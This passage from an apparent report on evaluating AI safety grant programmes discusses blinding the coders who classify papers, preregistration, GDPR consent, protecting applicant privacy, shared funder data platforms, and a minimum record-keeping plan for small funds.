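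The foundation planned to follow careers in this way over ten years, according to SNSF's *Cohort study takes a closer look at research careers*. Bendiscioli and colleagues report that it also intended to compare funded applicants with those who lost a draw, although its 2019 pilot used draws for only 12 proposals. A team at the University of Bern runs the survey, and rejected applicants may be franker with a university than with the body that turned them down. Kittelberger, Lüthi and colleagues (2022) describe in *Swiss National Science Foundation Career Tracker Cohorts (CTC)* how they used the foundation's records to shorten the survey for respondents. A safety fund that copied this design should word its main question, such as what share of their working time goes to safety, identically for funded and rejected applicants.

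The person who decides which papers count as safety work shouldn't know who got a grant. Suppose every applicant has ten papers, of which four are clearly safety and two are debatable. A coder who gives only grantees the benefit of the doubt will count six papers for each grantee and four for everyone else, which creates a false effect of 20 percentage points. This can happen even if the coder is honest, because knowing that a safety fund paid for a paper is a reason to read it as a safety paper.

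To hide which papers came from grantees, a colleague can remove names and acknowledgements and mix the two groups' papers together before the coders see them. Having two coders classify some of the same papers shows how far the results depend on personal judgement. The evaluator can also ask the coders to guess which papers came from grantees. If they guess much better than chance, they may have recognised the papers, and the evaluator should report this with the results.

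### Choosing the analysis before seeing the results

An evaluator has many reasonable choices to make, and could make them after seeing which ones give a pleasing answer. With five possible outcomes and four bandwidths there are 20 analyses. If the grant did nothing and the analyses were independent, the chance that at least one would be statistically significant is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Real analyses of the same people overlap, so the true chance is lower, but still far above the 5% a reader would assume.

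*Preregistration* means publishing the outcomes and the analysis on a dated public register before looking at the data. Tom Stafford, who leads a programme on funder experiments at RoRI, the institute behind the six-funder study, includes it in his definition of an experiment. He says that researchers should declare their primary outcome and analysis plan in advance and commit to sharing the results whatever they are (Stafford 2025, *ARMA Research Evaluation SIG Drop-In Session*). The commitment to share matters as much as the plan, because a fund could otherwise run the study privately on its own records and publish it only if the grants looked good.

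The plan for a study of safety grants should specify one main outcome and when to measure it. It should also state how coders will treat work that makes AI both safer and more capable, which baseline characteristics the analysis will adjust for, and how it will handle people who can't be traced. A cutoff study also needs a rule for choosing the bandwidth, and a lottery study needs one for handling winners who decline the grant. The evaluator can test the code beforehand on the real scores with made-up outcomes.

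Preregistration is less convincing for a study of past rounds, because the outcomes already exist and a fund's staff know what became of many of their grantees. The plan should therefore be written by an outside evaluator who doesn't know the applicants' scores or later careers, and the fund should release the scores only after the plan is public.

Studies would be easier to pool if funders recorded the same outcomes. Stafford describes work on a standard set of outcomes for funding experiments, with candidates such as the number of applications, the quality of projects and the attitudes of applicants. These mostly measure how well a funding process works, so safety funds would probably have to agree on their own measure of research direction.

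### Permission to use the data

Applicants give a fund their details so that it can decide whether to support them, and studying their careers is a different purpose. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which Britain has kept in similar form, restricts reusing personal data for new purposes. It gives scientific research with proper safeguards more freedom, but a fund still needs a legal basis and would be wise to get legal advice.

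For old applications, a private fund can ask people for consent or document why its legitimate interest in the study outweighs the intrusion on them. Public bodies usually rely on their official tasks instead. Asking for consent can bias the study, although it seems more respectful. If 90% of past grantees agree and only 40% of rejected applicants do, the rejected applicants who agree may be mostly those who stayed in the field. The comparison would then have the same flaw as one limited to people who reapplied. Where the law permits, telling everyone about the study and letting them opt out would be better. Data protection rules were one reason why evaluators of the Volkswagen Foundation's lottery left out unsuccessful applicants, so a fund should settle how it can use applicants' data before it commissions an evaluation.

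New applicants are easier to deal with, because the fund can ask for consent on its application form with a line such as "We may study your application, its scores and your later public work to learn what our grants achieve, whether or not we fund you. Your answer will not affect our decision." Applicants should answer before they know the result, so that the result can't influence who refuses. The study will then describe only the applicants who agree, but refusals won't create differences between those who were funded and those who weren't.

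The permissions in existing application forms may be too narrow for evaluation research. The applicant named on an Alignment Project form gives the AI Security Institute and its partners permission to process "data in this form". That wording doesn't mention later research or reviewers' scores, and listed collaborators don't give permission themselves. The European Commission tells users of its grants portal in some detail what it may do with their data, including checks and audits after a project has ended. A safety fund could describe its evaluation plans just as openly.

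Evaluators should work with *pseudonymised* data, in which a code replaces each name and someone else keeps the key. This reduces the risk to applicants but does not eliminate it, because anyone can identify an author by searching for a paper's title. Kittelberger and colleagues therefore also removed the names and countries of host institutions from the Swiss survey data.

Applicants' privacy is hardest to protect in small pools. Suppose the fund publishes the names of the three winners in its seven-person draw, and a study reports that none of the four losers still works on safety. Anyone who knows that a colleague entered the draw can then work out that the colleague lost and no longer works on safety, even though the study names nobody. Reporting several rounds together reduces this risk, as does leaving out results for groups below some minimum size, such as ten.

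Researchers can also lose access to data because of a leak. Thorne and colleagues discovered that one British research council had accidentally published the names, affiliations and project titles of unsuccessful applicants. They reported the leak to UKRI, and the council's recent funding decisions were still unavailable when they wrote their paper.

### A platform that funders already share

RoRI's *Funder Data Platform* describes a secure system in which research funders can pool confidential records. Each project has a closed workspace, and each funder decides which analysts may see its data and how much of it. A funder can transfer its records to the platform for preparation, or prepare them itself and send an anonymised version. RoRI also supplies a legal framework, which would otherwise take funders a long time to negotiate. Aarhus University in Denmark manages the platform, which will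 run until at least the end of 2027.

In the six-funder study, the researchers and funders developed a common script, which each funder used to extract the same information about its own applicants from a publication database. To protect privacy, the funders shared only totals and averages for each applicant, with no details of individual publications.

This is a good model for AI safety funds, but they would have to decide early what they want to know. The researchers had average citation rates, so they couldn't follow particular papers, and an average citation rate doesn't show what share of papers are about safety. A script for safety funds would have to classify each paper before calculating any totals. It could then return one count of papers clearly about safety and another that also includes mixed work.

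Safety funds have overlapping applicants, so, unlike the six funders, they would need to follow people from one fund to another. They could do this without exchanging names if each fund converted ORCID numbers into codes using the same formula and secret key, which would give a person the same code at every fund. The key has to stay secret because anyone who had it could identify applicants by running all known ORCID numbers through the formula and seeing which codes matched.

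RoRI built the platform for its members and partners. The partners it lists are mostly national research agencies and health funders, and none specialises in AI safety. But other researchers can apply for access, and a few safety funds might find it easier to join than to build something similar.

### What different funders could manage

A government body already collects much of the information it needs. Alignment Project applicants give the AI Security Institute a link to an ORCID, Google Scholar or LinkedIn profile and list their five most relevant earlier outputs, which would help an evaluator measure their previous work. The published questions don't cover other funding, but a question about it would be easy to add. A government body can also pay for a yearly survey and sign a data agreement with a university. Coordination may be harder, because the Alignment Project has several backers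 and one evaluator might need permission from organisations in different countries.

A small philanthropy can change its application form in an afternoon, but it probably has no data protection specialist and nobody with time to trace 70 rejected applicants. Its staff may also know many applicants personally, which makes it hard to classify their work impartially. The philanthropy would do better to keep good records and let a university or independent evaluator do the rest. Several small funds could share the cost.

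A minimum version would leave the way a fund chooses its grantees unchanged:

1. Ask on the application form for an ORCID number or profile link, other current or pending funding, and permission to use the data for research.
2. On the day of the decision, save a locked copy of the full list, with every reviewer's score, the final score, the decision, the amount and a one-line reason for any award or rejection that departs from the ranking. Add later changes, such as a declined grant, in a separate dated file.
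3. Have an outsider publish a short analysis plan before anyone looks up what applicants did next.
4. One year after the decision and again after three, have someone who doesn't know the results look up what each applicant is working on.
5. Publish the estimate and its standard error, whatever they are.

At 20 minutes a person, looking up all 100 applicants to the invented fund would take about 33 hours each time. If that is too much, the fund could trace only the 65 applicants within 20 points of its cutoff, which would take about 22 hours. A fund that can't manage even this should still do the first two steps, because it can't recover scores it has deleted, though someone can still search for papers and job histories years later.
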